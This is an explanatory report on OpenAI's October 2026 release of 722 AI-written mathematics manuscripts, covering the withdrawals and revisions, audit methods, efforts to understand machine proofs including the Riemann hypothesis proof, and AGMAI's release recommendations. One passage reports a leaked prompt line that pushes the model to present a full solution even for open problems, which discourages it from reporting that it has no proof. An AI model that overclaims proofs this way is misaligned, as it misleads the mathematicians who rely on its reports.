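Mismatches are much rarer in ordinary use than in this benchmark. If the model performed equally well on Paper2Lean's 494 items, it would catch about 18 of the 21 unfaithful ones and wrongly flag about 87 of the others. Only 17% of its flags would be correct, but a reviewer would have about 105 items to read instead of 494.

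## What happened when 722 manuscripts were released at once?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model to a public GitHub repository. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that in September the company had claimed to have solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but hadn't said which ones. Mathematicians complained that they couldn't check the claims without proofs, and the October release then gave them far more proofs than they could referee.

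### What the figures count

| Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI posed to the model |
| 722 | Manuscripts |
| 372 | Result families, each with a main result and any companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs |
| About 42% | Main results with a Lean formalisation, around 11 October |
| About three hours | Average computing per result, expressed as thinking time of ChatGPT Pro |

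The definition of a family comes from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A family has about two manuscripts on average, so the release contains fewer than 722 separate results.

Reports differ on how much of the release has Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 solved problems with code, which is 34% of 372. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives 42%, which would be about 156 results if each family has one main result. OpenAI may have added formalisations between the two reports, or the two counts may follow different rules.

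The rule makes a real difference, as one can see from Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, who examined 38 families chosen for the prominence of their problems. By 11 October, 19 of them had the label of a formalised main result. Another five had Lean code only for a companion result, so a looser rule would give 24. Xie did not compile any of the code. Some of the best-known claims on the list are:

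| Claim | Lean code for the main result |
| --- | --- |
| The Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | Yes, but only partly inspected |
| No algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions | No |
| The irrationality exponent of π is 2 | Yes |
| Two conjectures by Mahler on the volumes of convex shapes | For the symmetric case |
| The Unique Games Conjecture, on the limits of approximate algorithms | Yes |
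| Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^2.25 steps at most | Yes |
| Kakeya sets in four-dimensional space have dimension 4 | No |

The claim about π concerns how closely fractions can approximate it. The fraction 355/113 is unusually close, differing from π by only about 1/113^3.2. The manuscript claims that for any exponent k above 2, only finitely many fractions p/q are within 1/q^k of π.

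The usual method for multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n³ steps. The best previous exponent was about 2.37, according to the mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). Xie notes that the new proof doesn't supply an algorithm, so nobody can test the claim by running one and counting the steps.

### Why 372 out of 4,000 is not a success rate

Dividing the 372 published families by 4,000 problems gives 9.3%, but the share of problems that the model can solve could be much higher or lower. International Business Times reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. If the model also solved 400 problems that OpenAI left out as minor, the share would be 19%. If a fifth of the published families are wrong, it would be 7%. Families and problems also don't correspond one to one, because one family can answer several problems and some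 manuscripts claim only a partial solution.

It is also unclear where some of the problems came from. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) relays a Scientific American report in which several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. A model that chooses its own questions can favour those it can answer, and its success rate would then be a poor guide to how it does on problems that people choose.

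Publishing the failures would clear up much of this. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the magazine that OpenAI should publish them because that is how open science works.

The three-hour figure seems to be an average over successful attempts only. If all 4,000 attempts took three hours each, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each published family. The Free Press Journal also lists two results that took more than the standard procedure: the result about the zeta function and a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry.

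OpenAI did not publish its prompts, according to Scientific American, but thezvi quotes one line that has become public, which tells the model to give a full solution even if the problem is open. This instruction may stop the model from giving up too early, but, unlike the scoring in First Proof's third round, it also discourages the model from reporting that it has no proof. Without the rest of the prompts, readers can't tell whether the model received hints, such as which conjectures were probably false.

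A test with a known list of problems gives a very different success rate. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, collected conjectures from recent papers and drew 200 at random, at most one per paper. They gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol, the unresolved ones to a stronger version, and the remainder to GPT-6 Astra Pro. At every stage, the model could answer "unresolved".

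The models claimed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, which together would settle 62.5% of the conjectures. About 84% of these answers passed a review by another copy of the model that wrote them, but no experts checked them. The median cost per attempt was between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the stage.

Many of the answers had little mathematical value. One conjecture in number theory failed for the trivial group, which has a single element, and another failed for a graph with a single point. The people who posed them had probably forgotten to exclude such cases. Of the counterexamples from the first two stages that passed the review, the models classified about 60% as standard examples that a specialist would try anyway. OpenAI's 9.3% can't be compared with the 62.5%, because only the 9.3% excludes results that the company considered insignificant.

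### Corrections from October to December

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. One of the three was *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, which is about a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

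An error as small as a wrong sign can ruin a proof. A proof might show that a number isn't zero by writing it as the sum of two positive terms, such as 3 + 3. If the second term should have had a minus sign, the terms cancel and the argument fails, along with every later result that divides by that number.

Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae, following Scientific American, credits experts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the error through an internal audit.

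The company also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and a fix to an outdated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A revision therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a theorem was false, though Infobae's later article says some of the corrected papers had faults that invalidated their conclusions.

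By about 11 October, the repository held 719 manuscripts. Techno-Science still gives 372 families at that point, so readers can't detect the withdrawals from the number of families. The repository is the best place to find current counts, because OpenAI records corrections as new versions, keeps the old ones public and maintains a change log. News reports are less useful, and Infobae was still repeating October's figures at the end of November. Neither Infobae nor *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, also from November, mentions a fourth withdrawal. This is only weak evidence that there wasn't one, because Infobae's figures were old and the *Notes* describe only the corrections of the first few days.

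People outside OpenAI have checked parts of the release. By 20 October, Aryal had compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects, but he did so to measure the proofs, not to compare their statements with the manuscripts. Experts also worked through the proof about the zeta function. People at OpenAI had edited that paper to make it easier to read, which probably helped.

The claim about the zeta function no longer depends on that proof. The full Riemann hypothesis, now verified in Lean, puts every non-trivial zero at real part 1/2, so no zero has a real part above 7/8. The same family includes a similar claim about Dirichlet L-functions, which help describe how primes are spread across remainders. That claim doesn't follow from the Riemann hypothesis for the zeta function alone.

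The queue grew on 26 October, when OpenAI released a claimed proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension along with its announcement about Yang–Mills theory. If correct, the proof includes the four-dimensional result from three weeks earlier. Hindustan Times reports that the company also released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems.

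### How one expert narrowed the reading

Even deciding what to read was hard. OpenAI supplied a list of abstracts about 40 pages long, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut told The Verge that just going through it was overwhelming.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae, he told New Scientist that only seven seemed significant and only one was formally verified. So at least six of the seven had no formal verification and still needed a careful reading.

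Buzzard's selection removed three-quarters of the manuscripts, but the rest could still occupy one person for months. Hindustan Times says that many of the papers have more than 100 pages. At the June First Proof rate of a day and a half per 12 pages, a 100-page paper takes more than 12 days, and six such papers take 75 days.

Someone who chooses papers by significance could also miss a mistake in a minor paper that the important ones depend on. The sign error spread because two manuscripts used a construction from elsewhere in the release. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch he wasn't surprised that an error had spread between manuscripts. He thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean verification first. Based on the 42% figure, that first batch would have had about 156 results, and readers could have concentrated on the statements.

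### What mathematicians thought of the papers

The most enthusiastic reactions came within hours. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University on the zeta function: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, opens with the same remark and describes mathematicians as split between excitement and alarm. Nobody could have checked the proof by then, so these reactions are good evidence that the result would be important if correct, but not that it is correct.

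Michael Douglas of Harvard University said the day of the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and he ranked the release above the model's Navier–Stokes result. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at credited other authors better, an issue that had been contentious since the dispute in August. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some errors, possibly serious ones. He worried that more than half of the proofs had no Lean verification.

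Others could hardly read the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University says in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Many mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October were still critical of how AI companies were releasing their results.

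The papers are hard to read. Xie mentions manuscripts of 170 to 200 pages, arguments with nested limits and many parameters, and central ideas that a reader has to piece together from many sections. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and never claimed that they were polished papers.

Aryal found something similar in the Lean code. Proving a repeated piece once and then reusing it can often shorten a proof. The proofs in Mathlib achieve 73% of the shortening available this way, and OpenAI's achieve 31%. Part of the gap comes from automatic tactics, which OpenAI's proofs use more often. Among proofs that use none, the figures are 86% for Mathlib and 55% for OpenAI.

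Lee also prompted GPT-5.6 Sol for an assessment, which described at least one of the prominent results as a serious hallucination. This assessment is weak evidence unless it identifies a specific error. Almost all claimed proofs of famous conjectures are wrong, so a model that rejected them based on their titles alone would usually be right.

A paper can be correct, important and properly referenced and still be nearly impossible to follow, so the favourable judgements and the complaints can both be right. But poor writing makes correctness harder to establish, since fewer people will read to the end. The Association for Human Mathematics, founded in September to protect mathematics as a human activity, objected to the whole approach. It called the publication of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

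### How many of the results are wrong?

Nobody knows how many of the 722 manuscripts have problems, because most have had no close reading. OpenAI withdrew or revised 2.4% of them within days, including 0.4% that it withdrew. These figures are lower bounds on the share with problems. According to Fakti.bg, a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification.

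thezvi argues that the proofs must be fairly reliable, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found far more by now. How convincing this is depends on how much they have read. Roughly,

errors found = manuscripts × share read closely × share wrong × chance of noticing

Three withdrawals are compatible with both an excellent release and a very poor one. Suppose only 1% of the 722 manuscripts were wrong. If people had closely read half of all the manuscripts and noticed 80% of fatal errors, they would have found about three wrong ones. They would also have found about three if 40% of the manuscripts were wrong, but they had closely read only 2% and noticed half of the fatal errors.

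Readers also choose what to read, which could bias the result in either direction. Famous problems attract the most attention, and OpenAI may have checked those proofs more carefully than the rest. But a sceptic may start with the claims that look least plausible.

The error rate also depends on what counts as wrong. According to the *Notes*, the 11 preprints in which OSVerify found mistakes came from this release. Their error rate was 100% if every nontrivial mistake counts, but 0% if only a failed main conclusion does. Even if the 11 had been a random sample, finding no failed conclusions would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 24%, since at that rate 11 papers would all avoid failure about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

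A proper estimate would need an audit of a random sample, which could work like this:

1. Take the versions from 6 October, so that later repairs don't hide errors.
2. Divide the 372 families into those with a formalised main result and those without, and draw some at random from each group.
3. For formalised results, compile the code, list the axioms and compare the formal statement with the manuscript.
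4. For the others, have two experts read the whole argument, including any other manuscript that it relies on.
5. Use fixed grades, such as correct, repairable, failed and undecided, and publish them all.

Experts may give up on the least readable papers and grade them undecided. Leaving those papers out would make the release look better than it is.

Suppose the experts read 40 unformalised families and found that four had failed. The estimated failure rate for unformalised families would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 24%. If one of 20 formalised families also failed, say because its formal statement was wrong, the estimate for formalised families would be 5%. Unformalised families make up 58% of the release and formalised families 42%, so the weighted estimate for the whole release would be about 8%.

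The main obstacle is the experts' time. If each of the 40 unformalised families had one 100-page paper, reading these papers once at the June First Proof rate would take about 500 person-days, more than eight times the time the First Proof referees spent.

Nobody seems to have published an audit like this by the end of November 2026. Buzzard chose manuscripts by field and Xie chose families by prominence, so neither selection represents the whole release. Jenne and colleagues drew a random sample, but of conjectures from other papers, and they had language models do the checking.

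## How does a verified result become an understood one?

Even a full audit of the October release would show only which results are correct. A mathematician who understands a theorem can also explain why it holds, simplify the proof, say where the argument stops working and reuse its ideas. A small example shows the difference. These two formulas for π, both from before 1700, look unrelated:

π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …

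π/4 = 1/(1 + 1²/(2 + 3²/(2 + 5²/(2 + …))))

Lean could certify each of them separately, and a reader would have two facts. But both come from a rule that Leonhard Euler found in the eighteenth century. For any two different nonzero numbers a and b,

1/a − 1/b = 1/(a + a²/(b − a))

Replacing b with b + b²/(c − b) turns the left side into 1/a − 1/b + 1/c and adds another layer to the fraction on the right. Repeating this with the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on gives the sum on the left and the continued fraction on the right. After three terms, both sides equal 13/15.

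Anyone who has followed this can get a new formula at once. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on give

ln 2 = 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … = 1/(1 + 1²/(1 + 2²/(1 + 3²/(1 + …))))

We can also see that the rule fails when a and b are equal, because the right side then divides by zero. For example, it gives no value for the sequence 1, 1, 1, ….

### Tao's three stages

In a talk called "New Mathematical Workflows", which Panidapu summarises, Tao described three stages: generation, verification and digestion. The first two aim to establish whether the theorem is true, which gives a machine a clear target. Digestion means working out what people have learned from the proof and how it advances mathematics.

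Tao calls digestion "subjective and human-paced". It is subjective because no test shows when it is complete, and human-paced because people have to understand the result, which a seminar audience can't do any sooner with a faster computer.

When people write up their own proofs, they do much of the digestion along the way by connecting the result to earlier papers, describing the tools they had to invent, and commenting on which techniques worked. Tao calls these the implicit goals of writing a proof, and warns that AI may separate them from the explicit goal of having a proof. A language model may give a deep inequality as much space as a routine simplification, without indicating which is which. Alex Kontorovich uses "canonization" for the similar job, in formal mathematics, of making a result general, reusable and compatible with the rest of the field.

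In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tao said that idea generation has always been the prestige part of science. If so, the profession has had little reason to build spare capacity for understanding results. Machines have now sped up both generating and verifying them.

Tao also described a hypothetical case in which one machine has solved a problem and another has verified the solution, but no human expert can give a talk about it or answer questions. Panidapu wrote about this case in May 2026. Six months later, it was a fair description of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

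### Extracting ideas from 38 result families

The easiest way to understand many results is to show that they are all cases of one general result. Euler's rule does this for a class of series, and Yamamoto's theorem did it for 31 of the Ramanujan Machine's formulas. But this works only when the results share a structure. The October release covers subjects from number theory to mathematical physics, so its readers need other methods.

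Xie looked for reusable ideas in the 38 result families, which he calls "instruments". An instrument can be a new object, an inequality, a way of organising a proof, or an old tool in a new setting. The procedure has two stages:

1. An AI system reads the sources for one family, including any Lean files and the shortened reasoning trace where OpenAI released one. It usually picks out up to three candidate instruments and traces what each does in the proof. It then looks for earlier versions in the literature and grades each instrument as new, a new combination, incremental or unclear.
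2. A later review compares the reported theorem statements and some of the supporting arguments with the manuscripts, and corrects mistakes.

Each family gets a short card that lists the claim, the instruments, the known results it relies on, and the steps that need a closer look.

One card describes the claim that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for whole numbers. The manuscript assumes that one exists for fractions and runs two searches side by side. The first tries whole numbers in the equation and stops if it finds a solution. The second uses the algorithm to run a series of tests and stops if one fails, which must happen if the equation has no whole-number solution. One of the searches always stops, so the algorithm for fractions would also answer the question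 for whole numbers, which is impossible.

Xie graded this idea as new. An expert can read a card like this in a few minutes and see what to check, because the whole argument depends on the claim that one of the tests must fail. The result has no Lean proof, so that claim still needs checking.

Xie also found eleven patterns that recur across the families. Three are general strategies: proving that something exists without constructing it, turning an estimate into a search for the most extreme case, and building auxiliary structures that don't appear in the original problem. Five are borrowed tools: entropy and information, probability in problems that involve no chance, parity and characters over finite fields, rigidity theorems that make regularity assumptions unnecessary, and established methods in new settings. The other three are rediscovery without citation, consequences and proposed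 extensions, and differences between a result's label and its content.

Notably, some of the results use established methods in new settings. The claim about Thompson's group F, a famous test case in group theory, uses a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points. A proof about Chowla's conjecture in number theory uses a 2009 theorem about simple circuits. Few people know both subjects in such a pair well, so a language model's broad reading may give it the greatest advantage in making these connections.

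The best sign that an extracted idea is useful would be a new theorem that uses it, and Xie reports one. A circuit combines its inputs through layers of AND and OR gates. One of OpenAI's manuscripts shows that a certain problem needs very large circuits if they have only three layers. Xie took a lemma from it and obtained a bound for any fixed number of layers D, from three upwards. For n inputs, the number of gates is at least

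2^(c × (n log n / log log n)^(1/(D − 1)))

where c is a positive constant that depends on D. With three layers, the exponent grows slightly faster than the square root of n, and with four, slightly faster than the cube root. Xie has left the proof for a separate paper, and it will only be as reliable as the lemma.

Xie certified none of the proofs in the 38 families. The novelty grades are also provisional, and for some families the model compared ideas with the literature partly from memory, without a fresh search. Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of the largest human-built ones. Because an AI system did the first reading, a card could also make an idea sound better justified than it is in the manuscript. The cards can therefore guide readers to manuscripts but can't replace reading them. Still, a lemma can be correct and useful even if the proof around it fails, which is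 one advantage of working this way.

### Measuring proofs without reading them

Aryal treats formal proofs as data. He compares this to Johannes Kepler's use of Tycho Brahe's records of planetary positions to find laws that no single observation showed. For comparison with OpenAI's 96 Lean projects, Aryal also compiled three smaller collections by AI systems and two human research projects, all against the same version of Mathlib.

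The main comparison is between a proof and its "cut-free" form, in which every intermediate claim is written out again wherever the proof uses it. Suppose a proof needs the same 20-step argument five times. Writing it out each time takes 100 steps, while proving it once and citing it five times takes 25, a possible reduction of 75 steps. Mathlib's rate of 73% of the possible reduction would leave about 45 steps, and OpenAI's 31% would leave about 77.

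An intermediate claim that a proof uses only once makes the proof longer, because stating the claim adds text and avoids no repetition. This helps explain why so many of OpenAI's proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims.

Aryal also compared the mix of steps. OpenAI's proofs differ from Mathlib 5.8 times as much as a random sample of Mathlib differs from the rest of the library. Counting the output of each automatic tactic as a single step reduces this ratio to between 3.4 and 3.9. The comparison doesn't control for subject matter, so some of the difference may reflect the topics that OpenAI chose.

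OpenAI's proofs are longer mostly because they use more automation, and without it they are no more compressible than Mathlib's. The models therefore don't seem to produce unusually repetitive arguments, but they more often fail to isolate the piece that repeats, which is the piece a human reader would most like to see stated on its own. The measurements can show that such a piece exists, but not whether it is an interesting idea or routine bookkeeping.

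### A Hodge result that helps before anyone has checked it

The Hodge conjecture concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations. Roughly, it states that certain features of such a shape, detectable with calculus, always come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. One manuscript from October claims this for CM abelian varieties, which are higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves with unusually many symmetries.

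The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the conjecture had simplified his work by removing some technical difficulties, according to 72news.ru, which relayed a Financial Times report from late November. He was glad to have the problem solved but doubted whether anyone yet understood the proof, and he found the situation very strange.

The article adds that nobody had yet verified the proof. Xie lists no Lean code for the manuscript on CM abelian varieties, which is probably the one Kim meant. Mathematicians therefore have neither a certificate nor an explanation for the result, which puts it further behind than the Riemann hypothesis. Kim can still use the result by stating that his theorems depend on it, as number theorists did for decades with the Riemann hypothesis. But if the proof turns out to have a fatal gap, the technical difficulties will return.

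### The Riemann hypothesis after the certificate

Formalisation usually follows explanation. Mathematicians had been studying Maryna Viazovska's work on packing balls in 8 and 24 dimensions for years before Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify it in February 2026. For the Riemann hypothesis, however, the Lean code came before the explanation.

The proof is almost certainly correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the result. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

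The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge's library also contains the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all five main theorems at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 modules compiled, the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel accepted the 1,484,729 declarations behind them. The generalised hypothesis also implies the other half, on Dirichlet L-functions, of OpenAI's October claim about zeros with real part above 7/8.

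IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, because its rules predate AI systems that could do such work.

Alpöge has outlined the main idea. The hypothesis is about how regularly the primes occur. One way to measure this is to add the natural logarithm of the prime for each prime power up to X. For X = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is ln 2,520, or about 7.83. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this sum never differs from X by much more than √X.

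In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a similar statement in a setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. He counted the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most ten solutions. Checking whether a zero repeats requires derivatives, which whole numbers don't have.

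Alpöge's substitute is a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude suggested a chain of about √X links, which is 1,000 for X = 1,000,000. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea as a conflict between high divisibility and limited size. A simple version is that a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ must be zero or at least 1,024 in size.

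The proof is partly understood, but this outline may need correcting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge based his account of Claude's part on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

Within two weeks of the announcement, other people had produced several shorter or more readable versions:

| Date (2026) | Version | Length | What it lacks as an explanation |
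| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 November | Alpöge's Lean code | About 17 million lines | Any accompanying paper |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide, second version | 265 pages | Proofs of 13 hypotheses |
| 25 November | Readable Lean edition by Luke Sernau, his Anthropic colleagues and Claude | About 300,000 lines | An account in ordinary mathematical language |
| 25 November | Compact Lean edition by the same group | About 76,000 lines | An account in ordinary mathematical language |
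| Late November | Two long accounts in prose | 1,687 and 1,155 pages | Full independent review by people |
| 2 December | Olga Holtz's note | 6 pages | Most of the technical detail |

A widely reported 250,000-page version is missing from the table because Alpöge has said that the figure was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* also quotes him on the original code: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He expected much of it to be unnecessary. Two days after he admitted the joke, Sernau's group had cut the code by more than 99%. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that an advantage of simplifying a formal proof is that Lean can check after every change that it is still valid. The compact edition passed Rubinstein's checks within a day.

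Most of the original length was therefore unrelated to the difficulty of the mathematics. But the edition meant for readers is about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest proof isn't the easiest to follow. Aryal's measure of compression wouldn't capture this, because it gives shorter proofs a better score.

Rubinstein's guide shows most clearly how far the explanation had got. He wrote it with the help of three AI systems, in the style of classical number theory. The Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two other estimates. He proves the two estimates from known theorems and reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses, for which he relies on the Lean code. The guide therefore gives a human-readable argument except for the proofs of these 13 hypotheses. Readers can see exactly what each missing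 proof must establish, so different people can work on different ones.

Holtz, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to convey the main argument in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), she drew on the original code, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. MeteoWeb presents the six-page note as the missing piece everyone had been waiting for, which seems premature. If 265 pages leave 13 hypotheses unproved, readers of a six-page note must take most of the proof on trust. On the day the note appeared, IBTimes Australia was still reporting Oxford number theorist James Maynard's view that no human fully understood the proof. Both accounts can be true, because someone can grasp the plan of a proof long before they can defend every step.

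### How much does understanding matter?

72news.ru reports that Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, thinks the role of mathematics has always been to build structures and understand them, not merely to prove results. On this view, a certificate for the Riemann hypothesis is a promising start on that work. She also sees the proof as largely a victory for human mathematics, since it relies on structures that people created.

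Verification can make a proof easier to understand, because anyone who studies a verified proof, such as Alpöge's, knows they won't discover a fatal error. Readers of Masullo's rival draft have no such assurance, and Mowshowitz notes that Masullo himself says it is far from ready. But verification helps most in this way when the theorem is famous. Dozens of people volunteered their time and computers for the Riemann hypothesis, while most of the results in the October release will attract no such volunteers.

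Others hope that machine proofs will free people to do better work. Kim's experience supports this, since he could skip some technical difficulties and work on his own problem. Panidapu also reports much optimism that people will shift from finding proofs to turning them into usable mathematics. But she points out that working mathematicians have to digest the AI results, which leaves them less time for their own research. Somebody also has to pick out the correct solutions, which in the case of First Proof sat among "an enormous amount of garbage", according to the number theorist Daniel Litt.

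She describes mathematicians as getting their intuition from years of trying problems and getting things wrong. A senior mathematician who already has that intuition may do excellent work with a supply of machine proofs, but a student who never has to struggle with a problem may not develop the judgement needed to understand them. There is no evidence on this yet, because the supply is less than a year old.

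The case for opaque results is strongest when people need only the statement, as with Gary Miller's test for prime numbers. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, a number n is prime exactly when it passes a quick check for every base up to 2(ln n)², which is about 106,000 checks for a 100-digit number. The hypothesis guarantees the answer, and a programmer doesn't need to know why the hypothesis is true. (Other tests already gave guaranteed answers without it, so the practical gain is small.) IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* makes the same point about the many theorems that depended on the hypothesis.

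In the same article, Hector Pasten says that a proof that is both correct and understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". A certificate doesn't supply that dictionary, and it doesn't directly help someone who needs a slightly different theorem, because only the method shows how far the result extends.

People may be able to reuse a proof without a full human explanation of it. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to the Dedekind zeta functions of two classes of number systems. If this is right, the reuse happened within nine days. Root.cz reports that an independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles, but also that it relies on three external axioms, which stand for published theorems. Somebody still has to compare each axiom with its theorem.

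## What rules for release and review have been proposed, and are they followed?

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in the post *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems and that a new group of outside mathematicians would advise the company on how to present the results. The group, AGMAI, published its recommendations eight days later, and OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts a week after that.

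### An independent group without power

Several of AGMAI's nine members had dealt with AI proofs before. Timothy Gowers had helped check the unit-distance disproof, Nikhil Srivastava had helped organise First Proof, and Melanie Matchett Wood had criticised OpenAI in May for not crediting earlier ideas.

OpenAI had first approached some of them about an external advisory board. According to AGMAI, they agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead, and members take no payment. Hairer (2026), a member, adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they can speak freely in public, apart from the usual confidentiality, and that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical and legal support. He traces OpenAI's approach to an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed by then. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*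 quotes what seems to be the same letter. Its 25 original signatories complain that companies often rush to announce solutions, without time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work.

AGMAI can only give advice. Hairer admits that AI companies can ignore it or use it for publicity, and that nine people can't represent the full range of opinion in mathematics. *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) reports that the group won't advise OpenAI on how fast to advance its internal mathematical research. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the October results as confirmed by the group, but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group said its participation did not validate them.

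Before writing its recommendations, AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views through an online form and received more than 600 replies in about a week. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) reports that a clear plurality of respondents (the largest group, but possibly less than half) supported the recommendations. People chose whether to reply, and the questions concerned one case, in which OpenAI had announced many results without details. The survey is therefore good evidence of substantial support among mathematicians who felt strongly enough to answer, but weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

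### What AGMAI asks of AI companies

AGMAI begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. The rest of its advice is for companies that continue such testing anyway.

If a mathematician fully understands a result, AGMAI wants that person to post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. For results that nobody understands yet, it asks the company to search the literature before release and cite the papers that introduced the ideas, even if its model found them independently. This would have covered the complaint in August about the proof on packing balls. The company should also have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. AGMAI accepts that models may not reach human standards, but still expects companies to do their best.

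The papers should then go into scholarly repositories that no AI company controls. Each paper needs a permanent identifier so that others can cite it, and a record of changes so that they can tell whether a result they relied on has changed.

For each result, AGMAI wants the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, had called for similar disclosure after the Navier–Stokes announcement, as in experimental science, where researchers describe their set-up as well as their results. A commenter objected that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks people to document their inspiration. Woit replied that he wanted mathematicians to know how the new tools get their results, so that they can decide how to deal with the tools, and that reproducibility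 wasn't his concern. Disclosure would also settle disagreements about cost. For the ten results OpenAI published in August, Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, gives a cost of less than $2,000 each, while noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* gives about $2,000 for all ten.

AGMAI also wants companies to formalise proofs as far as possible and, where this would cause unacceptable delays, to state how much they have formalised. It recommends that each Lean project include a challenge file containing the trusted statement, for use with `comparator`. It also suggests adding data that link a paper's text to the matching code. These links would have made it easier for readers to find the differences between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof.

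For a bulk release, the company should explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. AGMAI also proposes that companies pay for the work of understanding their results. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide who gets the money, to keep the companies from steering that work.

### How the October release compares

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did in October | Verdict |
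| --- | --- | --- |
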